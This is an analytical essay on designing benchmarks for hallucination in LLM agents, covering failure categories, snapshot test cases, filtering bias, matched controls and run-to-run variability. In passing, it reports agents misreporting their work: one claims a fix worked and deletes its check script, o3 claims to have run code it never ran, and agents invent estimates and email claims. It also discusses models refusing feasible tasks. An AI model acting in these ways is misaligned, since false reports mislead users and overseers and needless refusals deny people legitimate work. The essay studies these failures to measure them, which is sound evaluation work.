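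The rarer a type of failure is, the more trajectories are needed to find it. AgentHallu's pilot set of 140 was probably large enough for its five main categories, but less reliable for rare failures. If a type of failure occurs in a share *p* of trajectories, the chance that it never appears among *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A failure that occurs in 1% of trajectories therefore has about a 24% chance (0.99¹⁴⁰) of never appearing in a set of 140.

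The same formula gives a stopping rule. If a new random sample of 300 trajectories contains no failure outside the list, one can be about 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than 1% of trajectories. This holds only for trajectories from the same agents and tasks, collected in the same way. AgentHallu excludes runs that end without an answer, so collecting more trajectories with the same filter would never show that the list needs a category for agents stopping silently.

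New categories also need checking against successful runs, in case they describe normal behaviour. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate problems, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so a category called "repeats a step" would mostly catch ordinary exploration. MIRAGE-Bench avoids this by testing agents that have already repeated the same useless action at least three times. A category has to exclude faithful behaviour, but it doesn't have to predict failure, since an agent can invent something and still reach the right answer.

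### False reports of finished work

Existing benchmarks cover several kinds of failure on such a list only thinly, including false reports of success. MIRAGE-Bench tests for these in software repair, as part of its flawed-history setting. In the example on which these cases are based, an agent ran a script to check its fix, and the output still contained the rows of zeros caused by the bug. The agent wrote that every sample now had non-zero probabilities, deleted the script and submitted the fix. In tests of this kind, GPT-4o hallucinated 31% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 19%. But every case involves code with a visible sign of failure, so none would catch an agent that tells its user it has booked a room when it never opened the booking system.

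*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) shows that simple programs can catch many such failures. In seven runs the agent stopped without delivering anything, and a check for whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven. That check would miss an agent that ends with a confident message, so Dubey also compared the agent's closing statement with the log. One program recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received, and another checked whether it had made every required call. The recalculation alone caught 60% of failures, and adding the check on required calls raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 runs.

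This works because the tasks had a numerical answer and a known list of necessary calls. Many office tasks have neither, but a benchmark could still include a set of tasks that have both, and settle most questions about false completion without a judge model.

### Invented tool results

An agent can also claim to have used a tool it never used, or report output a tool never returned. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, and defended the claim when questioned. AgentHallu and LexAgentHallu have no category for such claims. AgentHallu's tool-use subcategories cover the calls an agent makes or fails to make, and LexAgentHallu's cover wrong calls and misread output. An invented result would have to go under a neighbouring label and could not be counted separately.

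Invented results may be too rare to collect by waiting for them to occur. Dubey planned a study of spontaneous fabrication that needed at least ten hallucinations, but the 55 planned runs produced only two. All 175 runs without deliberately introduced faults produced nine hallucinations, and the agent invented its input data in only two of these. At that rate, a team would need almost 9,000 runs to gather 100 examples of invented input data. This figure is only a rough guide, because most of the models in Dubey's study were small and the rate for o3 was evidently higher.

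Dubey therefore provoked 26 fabrications and checked whether each number the agent stated could be traced to a tool result. The check caught all 26, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as about 89%. A benchmark will also have to provoke fabrications, for example by having a tool return nothing, and it will need another method to detect invented actions that leave no number to trace.

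### Long runs

AgentHallu's trajectories average 7.6 steps. Only 141 of the 693 have more than ten, and the longest has 43. MIRAGE-Bench tests one decision at a time, so it can show whether an agent overlooks something in its history but not how a false belief develops afterwards. LexAgentHallu puts all memory failures into one subclass.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes what such tests can miss. In the AI Village, a project in which several AI agents work together over long periods, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up claims, and AI Digest leaves open whether some of them were lies. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. One of the agents, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tried to work out why nobody was replying.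 A short test could have caught the first invented address, but it could not have shown whether the agents would later connect the lack of replies to the invented addresses.

The simplest remedy is to add run length to the grid. A benchmark could group its cases by run length, with one group for runs of several hundred steps, and report how many cases each group contains. Readers could then spot an untested run length as easily as an empty cell.

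### Images

AgentHallu and MIRAGE-Bench contain only text. In MIRAGE-Bench, the agent reads each web page as an accessibility tree, a structured text description made for screen readers. Most models hallucinated in no more than 2% of the pop-up cases, and the highest rate was 15%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The text format probably explains these low rates, because a pop-up usually appears at the end of the text and leaves everything else readable. In a screenshot, it can cover the button the agent needs. EnvDistraction, which gave agents only screenshots, found both general and specialised models easy to distract.

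A low failure rate in the pop-up row does not justify dropping it, because an agent that works from images may fail the same test. The grid therefore needs separate columns for text and screenshots. The weaker models' perfect scores are also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may have overlooked the text at the end of the page, in which case they would also overlook a pop-up that mattered.

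### Errors passed between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's fabrication becomes part of another's context, and the second agent may then be faithful to its context while acting on false information. AgentHallu contains 187 trajectories from Magentic-One and OWL, two frameworks in which a coordinator assigns work to specialised agents, but it has no category for messages between agents. Zhou and colleagues limited LexAgentHallu to single agents so that they could attribute errors more clearly.

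The best-known list of multi-agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups they fall into as faults in the system's design, such as a missing rule for when to stop; breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and poor checking of results. The categories seem reasonably stable. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that a language model applying them agreed with experts 94% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77.

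Not all the failures in MAST are hallucinations, so a hallucination benchmark cannot adopt the whole list. An agent that ignores another agent's message fits the MIRAGE-Bench definition because it is unfaithful to its history, whereas a system without a stopping rule is badly designed but not hallucinating. Each of the 14 types needs checking against the benchmark's own definition before it becomes a row in the grid.

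Pitre and colleagues studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents debated a question over several rounds, and their results suggest which kinds of failure matter most. In 94.9% of the runs, the agents failed to recover from an error or to accept a correction. Individual reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. Many failures first appeared in the second round, when the agents had just seen one another's answers. After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely as the baseline to ignore a tool's result, which is a hallucination under MIRAGE-Bench's definition.

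To reproduce this, a test case has to include both a false claim from another agent and evidence that contradicts it. AgentHallu's penguin case includes a false claim, the wrong species supplied by the user, but apparently no evidence that contradicts it.

The list of failures also depends on how the agents share information. MAST's runs come from systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private from one another, and finds failures with no equivalent in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. Three of MAST's types, including the loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own history. The columns of a grid for multi-agent systems should therefore cover how the agents share information as well as the software they work in.

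## Building the test cases

Every filled cell in such a grid needs test cases, which are hard to make because a run may last dozens of steps, only one of which could lead the agent to invent something. A second run from the same starting point may never reach that step. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in MIRAGE-Bench by using snapshots as test cases. Each snapshot holds everything the agent had in view just before a decision, so a tester can give it to any model and ask for the next action.

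### From a run to a snapshot

The invented estimate of "1-2 weeks" for inspecting code repositories shows how the method works. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave it to Sarah Johnson, the chief technology officer of TheAgentCompany, who is played by a language model. Her private instructions were to approve the removal of the repositories if someone explicitly asked, and otherwise to avoid the subject. Instead she asked how long the inspection would take and whether it would disrupt development, and the agent made up both answers.

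Zhang and colleagues found this exchange in runs that TheAgentCompany's developers had published. It became the model for their out-of-scope queries. They turn patterns like this into test cases in five steps:

1. Choose or edit tasks that are likely to produce the situation, and run agents on them for tens of steps.
2. Discard runs that failed for other reasons, and runs with hallucinations of a different kind.
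3. Find the step at which the trigger is already in the model's input and the input contains enough evidence for a faithful choice.
4. Store the complete input at that step: the instructions, the history and the current observation.
5. Have another model rewrite part of the observation, and nothing else, to produce variants.

The requirement of enough evidence in step 3 makes the test fair. When Sarah's question arrives, neither the task nor the chat mentions a duration, so the agent can respond faithfully by saying that none was given or by asking the user who assigned the task. In the WorkArena task of sorting incidents by the non-existent field "Company eye", the agent cannot know that the field is missing until it has opened the list of columns, so it is right to look for it. A snapshot taken before the list is opened would count this sensible behaviour against the model.

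Finding the right step can take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues report that language models could not reliably spot the step where a WorkArena task becomes visibly impossible, so the researchers read each run by hand, which limited how many cases they could make. Other situations were easier to automate, and for these they mostly used o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

| Situation | Models that wrote the history | What the researchers edited | How they found the step |
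|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question, TheAgentCompany | Llama 3.3 70B | Inserted a colleague's reply | o4-mini looked for the message to the colleague |
| Failed switch between chats, TheAgentCompany | Llama 3.3 70B | Replaced the next page with a copy of the previous one | o4-mini looked for the switch |
| Impossible request, WorkArena | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Nothing, since the tasks already contained the request | By hand |
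| False diagnosis, SWE-bench | GPT-4.1 | Added a wrong explanation to the bug report before the run | o4-mini looked for the point where the agent was ready to edit |
| Unresolved bug, SWE-bench | GPT-4o | Nothing | Cut the run after the last test output, before the agent submitted |
| Repeated action, WebArena | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 72B | Nothing | A script looked for the third and sixth repetition |

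Zhang and colleagues stress that their triggers occur naturally and are not adversarial. That is true of the situations, but in half of these rows somebody also edited the individual cases. Some edits require more trust from the reader than others. The failed chat switch requires the least, because it involves no invented text and an agent really would see the old page again after a click that does nothing.

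### Variants written by a model

The cases modelled on Sarah's question are among the most artificial. The run with the "1-2 weeks" answer supplied the idea, but the histories and questions come from two other models. Llama 3.3 70B produced the histories by running every task that involves messaging a colleague, with the simulated colleagues switched off so that nobody replied. For each message, o4-mini wrote three replies, each of which had to explain why the colleague could not answer yet and ask for a concrete detail, such as how long a meeting would run. It then inserted each reply into the page's accessibility tree, directly under the agent's message.

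To check the edits, Zhang and colleagues compared an original snapshot with four variants, using two measures of similarity. The normalised tree-edit distance is the smallest number of nodes that one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one page's tree into the other's, divided by the size of the larger tree. Its mean was 0.0088, so less than 1% of the structure had changed. Jaccard similarity treats each page as a set of lines, A and B, and divides the number of lines they share by the number that appear in either:

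J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Its mean was 0.9911, where 1 would mean identical sets.

A model that has to reprint a long page with a single change may accidentally drop a button or renumber a link, but these figures show that o4-mini rarely did. Otherwise, the scores mainly reflect the length of the page. If a page has 450 different lines and the variant replaces two of them, the Jaccard similarity is 448/452, or 0.991, whatever the new lines contain.

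The checks do not show that the variants are realistic. Zhang and colleagues call the synthetic pages nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but their evidence is a side-by-side example with matching structure. A better test would mix real replies with generated ones and ask people to tell them apart.

More importantly, they also don't show that the new question is unanswerable. The prompt for writing replies gave o4-mini the chat page but not the agent's task instructions, so o4-mini could have asked about the meeting's length even if the instructions contained it. An agent that then gave the correct length would be faithful, but the judge would probably mark it as hallucinating, because the judge's prompt is written on the assumption that the agent lacks the answer. Someone needs to check each variant, or at least a random sample, against the agent's full input to confirm that the answer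 is absent.

Four variants that share 99% of the page, along with the same instructions and history, are closer to one case asked in four ways than to four independent cases. Zhang et al. argue that the variants call for completely different reasoning. Perhaps some do, but a model that tends to answer whatever a colleague asks will fail all of them for the same reason. More variants help measure how sensitive a model is to the wording of the question, but they are much less useful for predicting how it would behave in a new task, and any error bars have to allow for that.

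### What a frozen moment leaves out

Suppose a model receives Sarah's question and searches for the audit notice instead of answering. That may be the best action, since the notice might give the dates. In a live run, a tester would see whether the agent found the dates, admitted it could not answer or made something up. A snapshot ends with the first action, so MIRAGE-Bench scores the search as "incomplete", its middle category. Zhang and colleagues accept that searching would be faithful if the agent later recognised that it could not answer, and that their method cannot show whether it would.

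Their published scores allow a rough estimate of how much this leaves open. Besides the hallucination rate, MIRAGE-Bench reports an average "utility score" for each model. Assume that an incomplete action earns half as much as a faithful one, and let f and i be the shares of faithful and incomplete actions. On impossible requests, GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of cases and had a utility score of 0.243, which gives:

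f + i = 1 − 0.593 = 0.407

f + i/2 = 0.243

Hence GPT-4o reported the problem in only about 8% of cases (f), and in about 33% (i) it did something whose outcome nobody saw. If all the cases in i had ended in a made-up column, its hallucination rate would have been about 92%.

The history is a further problem, because the model under test did not write it. The model reads reasoning and sees clicks that the snapshot presents as its own. In the tests of repetition, GPT-4o mini or Qwen2.5 72B had already clicked on something useless three or six times. A better model might never have entered the loop, and the snapshot tests only whether it gets out. The chance of a failure in ordinary work is a product of two things:

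P(failure) = P(reaching the situation) × P(failing once there)

A snapshot measures how often a model fails once it is in a given situation, but not how often it gets into that situation. If model A gets into a loop in 10% of its tasks and fails to escape in 30% of those, while model B gets into one in 1% of its tasks and fails to escape in 60%, A fails half as often as B on snapshots. In use, however, loops cause A to fail in 3% of its tasks and B in only 0.6%.

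Continuing another model's history may also affect some models more than others. Four of the models that wrote histories for MIRAGE-Bench (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B) were also tested on it, so they sometimes continued their own histories while the other models continued one they hadn't written. It is unclear which is easier. A team could find out by taking a few dozen tasks, letting each model produce its own history up to the same decision, and comparing the results with those from the shared snapshots.

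Finally, a snapshot cannot show errors building up. Relying on the "1-2 weeks" estimate, Sarah might approve the shutdown and tell her developers to plan for a two-week interruption. She might also ask where the estimate came from, and the agent would have to retract it or invent a source. An agent may also notice its mistake a step later and correct it, so the snapshot would count a hallucination that would have done little harm.

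### Live runs, recordings and expert questions

Running agents live avoids these problems but takes a lot of setup. Zhang and colleagues had to host three environments in software containers and one on a virtual machine, use a commercial business platform for another, and set up a database with simulated customers for the last. Anyone repeating the test live would need to do the same. Live runs also give the tester little control. Sarah asked her question against her instructions, and in the next run she might agree instead, leaving nothing to test. A tester can rewrite her instructions so that she always asks, which makes the run less spontaneous but keeps the rest of it live.

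AgentHallu uses complete recordings instead. Liu and colleagues took questions from eight existing datasets, including school-competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general trivia and tasks that require calling software functions. They ran these through seven agent frameworks, which produced 693 trajectories, nearly half of them using GPT-4.1. They removed runs with only one or two steps because these were too short to be useful. To prepare the suggested attributions that the annotators checked, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote out how to reach the known correct answer. The ten annotators all had graduate-level training in AI.

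AgentHallu tests whether a model acting as a judge can read a finished run and tell that something went wrong, and where. Because the runs are already over, they cannot be used to measure how often a new agent hallucinates. Unlike snapshots, however, the recordings preserve the course of an error from its first step to the final answer.

LexAgentHallu fixes only the question and lets each agent produce its own run. An agent's earlier mistakes can therefore affect its later steps, as they would in practice. Zhou and colleagues collected questions from five Chinese legal benchmarks and from the last three years of China's national judicial examination. Each of the 3,414 questions they kept has an answer checked by people with legal training and a list of possible errors to look for, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted and experts revised. The general-purpose agents have 14 tools, which can look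 up a statute, find similar cases or search the public web. The web search makes runs harder to compare, though, because pages can change between runs.

The expert checking may be less thorough than it sounds. Two experts did all the annotation in 21 days, working roughly 170 to 250 hours in total, or about 3 to 4.5 minutes per question. This could be enough for an exam question with an official answer, but it seems very little for writing a model answer from scratch or inspecting a long list of possible errors in a case analysis.

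| Approach | Cost | Realism | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live environments | High for every model tested | The agent faces the results of its own actions | Low: the trigger may not occur, and runs diverge |
| Snapshots (MIRAGE-Bench) | High at first, then one action per case to generate and judge | Mostly real pages, but a borrowed history and no next step | High: every model gets the same input |
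| Annotated recordings (AgentHallu) | High at first, then one reading per run | Whole runs, but only by the agents that made them | High, but only judges can be tested |
| Expert-checked questions with live tools (LexAgentHallu) | Expert time at first, then a full run and its judging per case | The agent writes its own history, mostly on benchmark and exam questions | Medium: same question, changing search results |

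Snapshots are the best base for a shared benchmark because most teams can afford to run them and every team gets the same input. The benchmark also needs a smaller set of live runs built from the same tasks. If the models rank similarly on both, the snapshots are a reasonable substitute for live runs. If the rankings differ, the live runs should be given more weight, and the comparison will show which situations the snapshots misrepresent.

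### How filtering changes the rate

Benchmark designers usually discard easy cases, because a case that every model passes costs money to run and doesn't help distinguish between models. But a hallucination rate calculated on the remaining cases applies only to those cases.

To build LexAgentHallu, Zhou and colleagues gave each closed-ended question to six models, four times each, and kept it only if all 24 attempts failed. If the models were guessing at random among four options, a question would have only about a 0.1% chance (0.75²⁴) of being kept. The remaining questions are therefore mostly ones that models get wrong systematically. They will also include some that the models answered correctly but the answer key marked as wrong. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 questions have a wrong key and that the filter keeps 500 questions in all. If most of the 100 faulty questions are kept, they make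 up nearly a fifth of the benchmark. The experts' checks are therefore very important, and a few minutes per question may be too little.

The filter does not explain all of LexAgentHallu's high rates. Zhou and colleagues did not select open-ended questions for difficulty. They kept all of one source because it came with expert scoring rules, and used a model to pick the highest-quality items from others. Yet nearly every run on open-ended tasks such as case analysis contained at least one legal error, compared with about 82% of runs on legal knowledge questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that short answers leave less room for mistakes, which seems right. This means the overall rate depends on the mix of long and short tasks as well as on question difficulty.

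For AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues filtered the trajectories using four of the 13 models they then evaluated (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B). Each of the four judged every trajectory and named the responsible step, and any trajectory on which all four agreed was dropped. This filter can lower a model's measured accuracy without any change in the model. For example, if one of the four is right about 700 of 1,000 trajectories, and all four agree and are right on 400 of those, dropping the 400 leaves that model right on 300 of 600. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%.

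The other nine models lose easy cases too, but they would not have been right on all of them, so the filter probably lowers their scores a little less. That might help explain why GPT-5-mini, which took no part in the filtering, found the responsible step slightly more often than GPT-5 (35.0% against 32.7%). The filter also complicates comparisons with older datasets. Liu and colleagues found that three leading models scored about 18% lower on average on AgentHallu than on three earlier tests of hallucination detection, and they attribute this to longer runs and a wider range of errors. Removing the cases on which strong models agreed would have produced some of the gap anyway.

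In AgentHallu, 443 of the 693 runs contain hallucinations. The filters affected that share, and Liu and colleagues also deliberately balanced the categories, so it doesn't measure how often agents hallucinate. Neither benchmark gives a hallucination rate for ordinary use or was intended to.

MIRAGE-Bench selects moments that tend to set off hallucinations, rather than moments that are difficult. Its unresolved-bug cases come from runs in which GPT-4o had submitted a faulty fix, yet GPT-4o hallucinated in only 31% of them when it faced the same moments again in the benchmark. A different version of the model or a different prompt may explain part of the drop. But some drop was to be expected, because cases picked for a model's failures can include moments that the model usually handles correctly.

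Designers can limit the damage in three ways. They can filter with models they do not intend to rank, and they can publish how many cases each filter removed so that readers can see how far the remaining set is from the original pool. They can also keep a random sample of the unfiltered cases as a separate group. If the original tasks resemble real work, the hallucination rate on that sample is the benchmark's best estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

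### Matched controls

A model that declines everything has a hallucination rate of zero on MIRAGE-Bench's unachievable goals, as it does on AA-Omniscience. It also gets the highest possible utility score on those goals, although it would be useless. The remedy is to pair each case with a control that is identical except that the requested item exists, so the right action is to carry on.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, show how to build such pairs automatically, starting from the solvable version. Their pipeline, FeasiGen, takes tasks that come with a fixed set of tools T. Several agents attempt each task, and the pipeline records which tools each successful run used, S₁ to Sₖ. The tools that appear in every successful run count as critical:

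C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ

Cheng and colleagues made 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 original ones by removing the tools that every successful agent had called. If T is the set of tools available for a task and C is the set removed, the agent is left with T′ = T \ C, with which the task should be impossible. For example, if every agent that managed to pay a bill called the payment tool, a copy of the task without that tool tests whether an agent notices that it can't pay the bill.

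The method can go wrong if all the agents share a habit, because a task may not require a tool that every agent chose. People checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. At that rate, as many as 60 tasks in the full set could still be possible, and an agent that carries on with one of them may be right.

Nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that it is better at distinguishing possible from impossible tasks. But GPT-5.5 completed only 51% of the original, possible tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost the same rate of wrongly continuing, completed 50%. The other seven models continued far more often on impossible tasks but completed 57% to 60% of the possible ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B may therefore just be quicker to give up. Success rates cannot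 settle this, because a model fails a possible task both when it refuses to try and when it tries and makes a mistake. Settling it would require measuring the share of possible tasks that each model declares impossible.

Such refusals may have occurred on τ-bench. Cheng and colleagues made an impossible version of a task only if all the models used for construction, including GPT-5.5, had completed the original. Of the 165 τ-bench tasks, 107 met this requirement, yet GPT-5.5 completed only 19% of the originals, or about 32, in the evaluation. The evaluation told models to judge whether a task was feasible before starting, which may have made them turn down tasks they could do. The construction runs may also have used more attempts or a looser standard of success.

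Controls would be easy to add to MIRAGE-Bench because the hard part, finding the decision step, is already done. In Sarah's case, the tester would add one sentence to the task instructions saying that the inspection will take three days. A faithful agent should then tell her three days, and one that says it does not know has overlooked its instructions. An agent that says "1-2 weeks" has contradicted the instructions, which is easier to prove than an unfounded guess.

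Other situations need other controls:

- Failed chat switch: show the page on which the switch has worked, so that the agent should go ahead and send the message.
- False diagnosis: give the original bug report, or one with a correct diagnosis, to see whether the model distrusts all explanations.
- Repeated action: use a history in which repetition makes sense, such as clicking "next" through several pages of results.
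- Pop-up: replace the advertisement with a notice that the agent has to deal with, such as an expired login.

The false-diagnosis cases already come close to this. Zhang and colleagues used only bugs that at least three of five models had fixed from the original report, so they know the task is solvable without the misleading text. The remaining step is to run each tested model on the original report from the same point.

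A control also has to look like its partner, or models may learn to tell them apart by their style. WorkArena's randomly generated field names, such as "Heavy shoulder" and "Life community", rarely resemble those of real fields. A model could score well by treating every strange name as a sign of an impossible task and never looking at the page. Crossing the two properties prevents this:

| | Field is on the page | Field is missing |
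|---|---|---|
| Ordinary name | "Company": sort by it | "Supplier": report the problem |
| Strange name | "Company eye", added to the page: sort by it | "Company eye": report the problem |

Only a model that checks the page gets all four right.

The controls matter more than their number might suggest, because most real tasks can be done. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are impossible, and that a model correctly refuses 18 of them but also refuses 10% of the possible ones. It will refuse 116 requests, 98 of which were possible. This model would score 90% on a benchmark made up only of impossible requests, even though about five in six of its refusals in use would be wrong.

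## Making the runs repeatable

Even with well-matched cases and controls, a score is unreliable if a model passes a case on one run and fails it on the next. A test is repeatable if the same team gets the same result when it reruns the test under the same conditions, and reproducible if another team gets that result with its own set-up. A test can be repeatable without being reproducible if each team's hardware returns the same text on every run but the text differs between teams.

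A benchmark is repeatable if its runs give the same hallucination rate within a stated margin, even if the agent's wording differs. A team can therefore remove the sources of variation it controls and average the results of repeated runs to reduce the effect of the rest.

### Sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the software draws at random according to the model's probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token.

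An agent reads its own earlier output, so a small difference near the start can change the whole run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect on 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Within each of the twelve combinations, the best and worst runs' scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A gain of two or three points between two single runs may therefore be luck.

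Setting the temperature to 0, as Zhang and colleagues did for the main results of MIRAGE-Bench, does not always make runs identical. When Bjarnason and colleagues tried it, their runs still differed and the scores varied about as much as before. In one example, two temperature-0 runs of Qwen3-32B on the same bug began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The next words were "search for the Paginator class" in one run and "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the agent looked in only one file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

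Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well an agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. Devstral-2, another programming model, scored almost the same at 0.2 and 0. A benchmark that requires temperature 0 may therefore penalise some models for a setting their users would never choose. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. A shared benchmark should instead use each developer's recommended settings, record them, and run the test several times.

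### Why temperature 0 still varies

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1008 to 1010.

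The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from many users in batches. The software divides up long sums differently for small and large batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model. The rounding errors are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks first.

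Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The remedy is to rewrite the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten software was slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, the faster of two rewritten versions took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26 seconds.

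Only a team that runs the model on its own machines can make this change, so it does not help with most commercial models. It also improves repeatability more than reproducibility, since another team may have different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size and the number and version of the graphics processors can all change a model's responses. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

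### What one deterministic score misses

Even a perfectly repeatable score can misrepresent how a model usually behaves. To check their main results, Zhang and colleagues ran each of three models three times on all of MIRAGE-Bench at temperature 1. Each cell in the table gives the hallucination rate from the single run at temperature 0, followed by the average of the three runs at temperature 1 with their standard deviation (a measure of how far the runs typically lie from their average).

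| Cases | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| History with repeated actions | 34.5%, then 23.3% ± 9.6 | 35.1%, then 23.2% ± 4.3 | 41.7%, then 47.1% ± 3.8 |
| History with errors | 31.1%, then 29.6% ± 1.7 | 37.7%, then 30.5% ± 6.3 | 33.8%, then 31.1% ± 2.7 |
| Unachievable goals | 59.3%, then 50.2% ± 5.7 | 55.7%, then 51.5% ± 3.5 | 60.0%, then 61.5% ± 4.1 |
| Out-of-scope queries | 32.3%, then 30.3% ± 3.1 | 49.6%, then 48.9% ± 5.8 | 26.6%, then 29.0% ± 2.7 |
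| All cases | 33.9%, then 30.2% ± 3.2 | 41.6%, then 38.3% ± 2.9 | 36.2%, then 36.5% ± 0.9 |

The overall rates are fairly close, and the three models stay in the same order. The size of the gaps between them is not stable, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gaps are robust. On histories with repeated actions, GPT-4o was 7 points better than DeepSeek-chat at temperature 0 and 24 points better at temperature 1. Temperature may not explain all of this change, because DeepSeek-chat could not complete the temperature-0 test, where some cases were too long for it.

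The two kinds of score can differ because temperature 0 in effect rounds the probability of hallucination in each case to 0 or 1. Suppose an agent has clicked the same dead link three times, and the model would click it again with probability 0.55 and try something else with probability 0.45. At temperature 1, it hallucinates in 55% of runs. At temperature 0, if the whole choice depends on one token, it clicks every time. If the probabilities were reversed, it would never click. Over many varied cases the rounding errors partly cancel out, but in a group of similar cases they may all go in the same direction.

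The most likely first token can even lead to the less likely kind of action. For example, a model might start its action with "click" 40% of the time and with "ask", "send" or "finish" 20% of the time each, where the last three all lead to an honest report of the problem. This model reports the problem in 60% of runs at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it always clicks, because "click" is the most likely first token.

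GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B may have done better on repeated actions at temperature 1 because a history full of repetition makes another repetition the most likely next step, and random sampling sometimes breaks the pattern. But DeepSeek-chat did worse, and three runs are too few to be sure of any of these shifts. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's average at temperature 1 is about 0% to 47%, which includes its temperature-0 score. The interval for Qwen2.5-7B, about 13% to 34%, just excludes its temperature-0 score of 35.1%. But three models and seven groups of cases make 21 such comparisons, so one result like this could easily arise by chance.

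The MIRAGE-Bench paper also gives two contradictory sets of overall averages for the stability check, both from the same runs. The set used in the table above puts GPT-4o at 30.2%, the lowest of the three models, while the other puts it at 41.5%, the highest. The second figure is probably a mistake, because GPT-4o had a lower rate than DeepSeek-chat in six of the seven groups. Readers can check this only because Zhang and colleagues published the rates for each group as well as the overall averages.

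### Silent updates to the model

A company can change a hosted model without changing the model's name. Some model names in MIRAGE-Bench's results, such as GPT-4o-2024-11-20, include a release date, but others, such as DeepSeek-chat, do not. Anyone who tests "DeepSeek-chat" today may get a different model from the one Zhang and colleagues tested.

Testers should use a dated version of the model wherever the provider offers one, and always record the dates of their runs. They should test competing models over the same period, alternating between them, so that a change partway through does not affect only one of them. The *Key Findings* of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to detect silent degradation. A small fixed set of cases is enough for this if the team first runs it several times to learn how much the score normally varies.

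When a hosted model's score shifts, the model may have changed, or a website or tool used in the test may have. Including an open-weight model, whose files the team can keep and run itself, helps identify the cause. If both models' scores shift, the cause is probably the test set-up, but if only the hosted model's score shifts, the provider has probably changed something.

### The scaffold

The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and when a run stops. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scaffolds on 300 office and software tasks. It gave every combination of scaffold and model the same files, starting state and scoring program, but let each scaffold keep its own prompts, tools and memory. It tested ten models on the 274 tasks without images or other media. For nine of them, the gap between the best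 and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100, and for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2.

Much of that large gap seems to come from a mismatch between the model and one scaffold, Goose. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose did not have, nearly all for reading files. Goose is designed for models to read text files through the command line, and other models did so. Qwen made no such mistakes in OpenCode, which has a file-reading tool.

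The smaller gaps are harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the same were true here, seven identical scaffolds would show a gap of about 4 points between best and worst by chance, so a gap of 5 points for one model is weak evidence that the scaffolds differ. The overall pattern is more convincing, since the scaffold Nanobot came last with six of the ten models.

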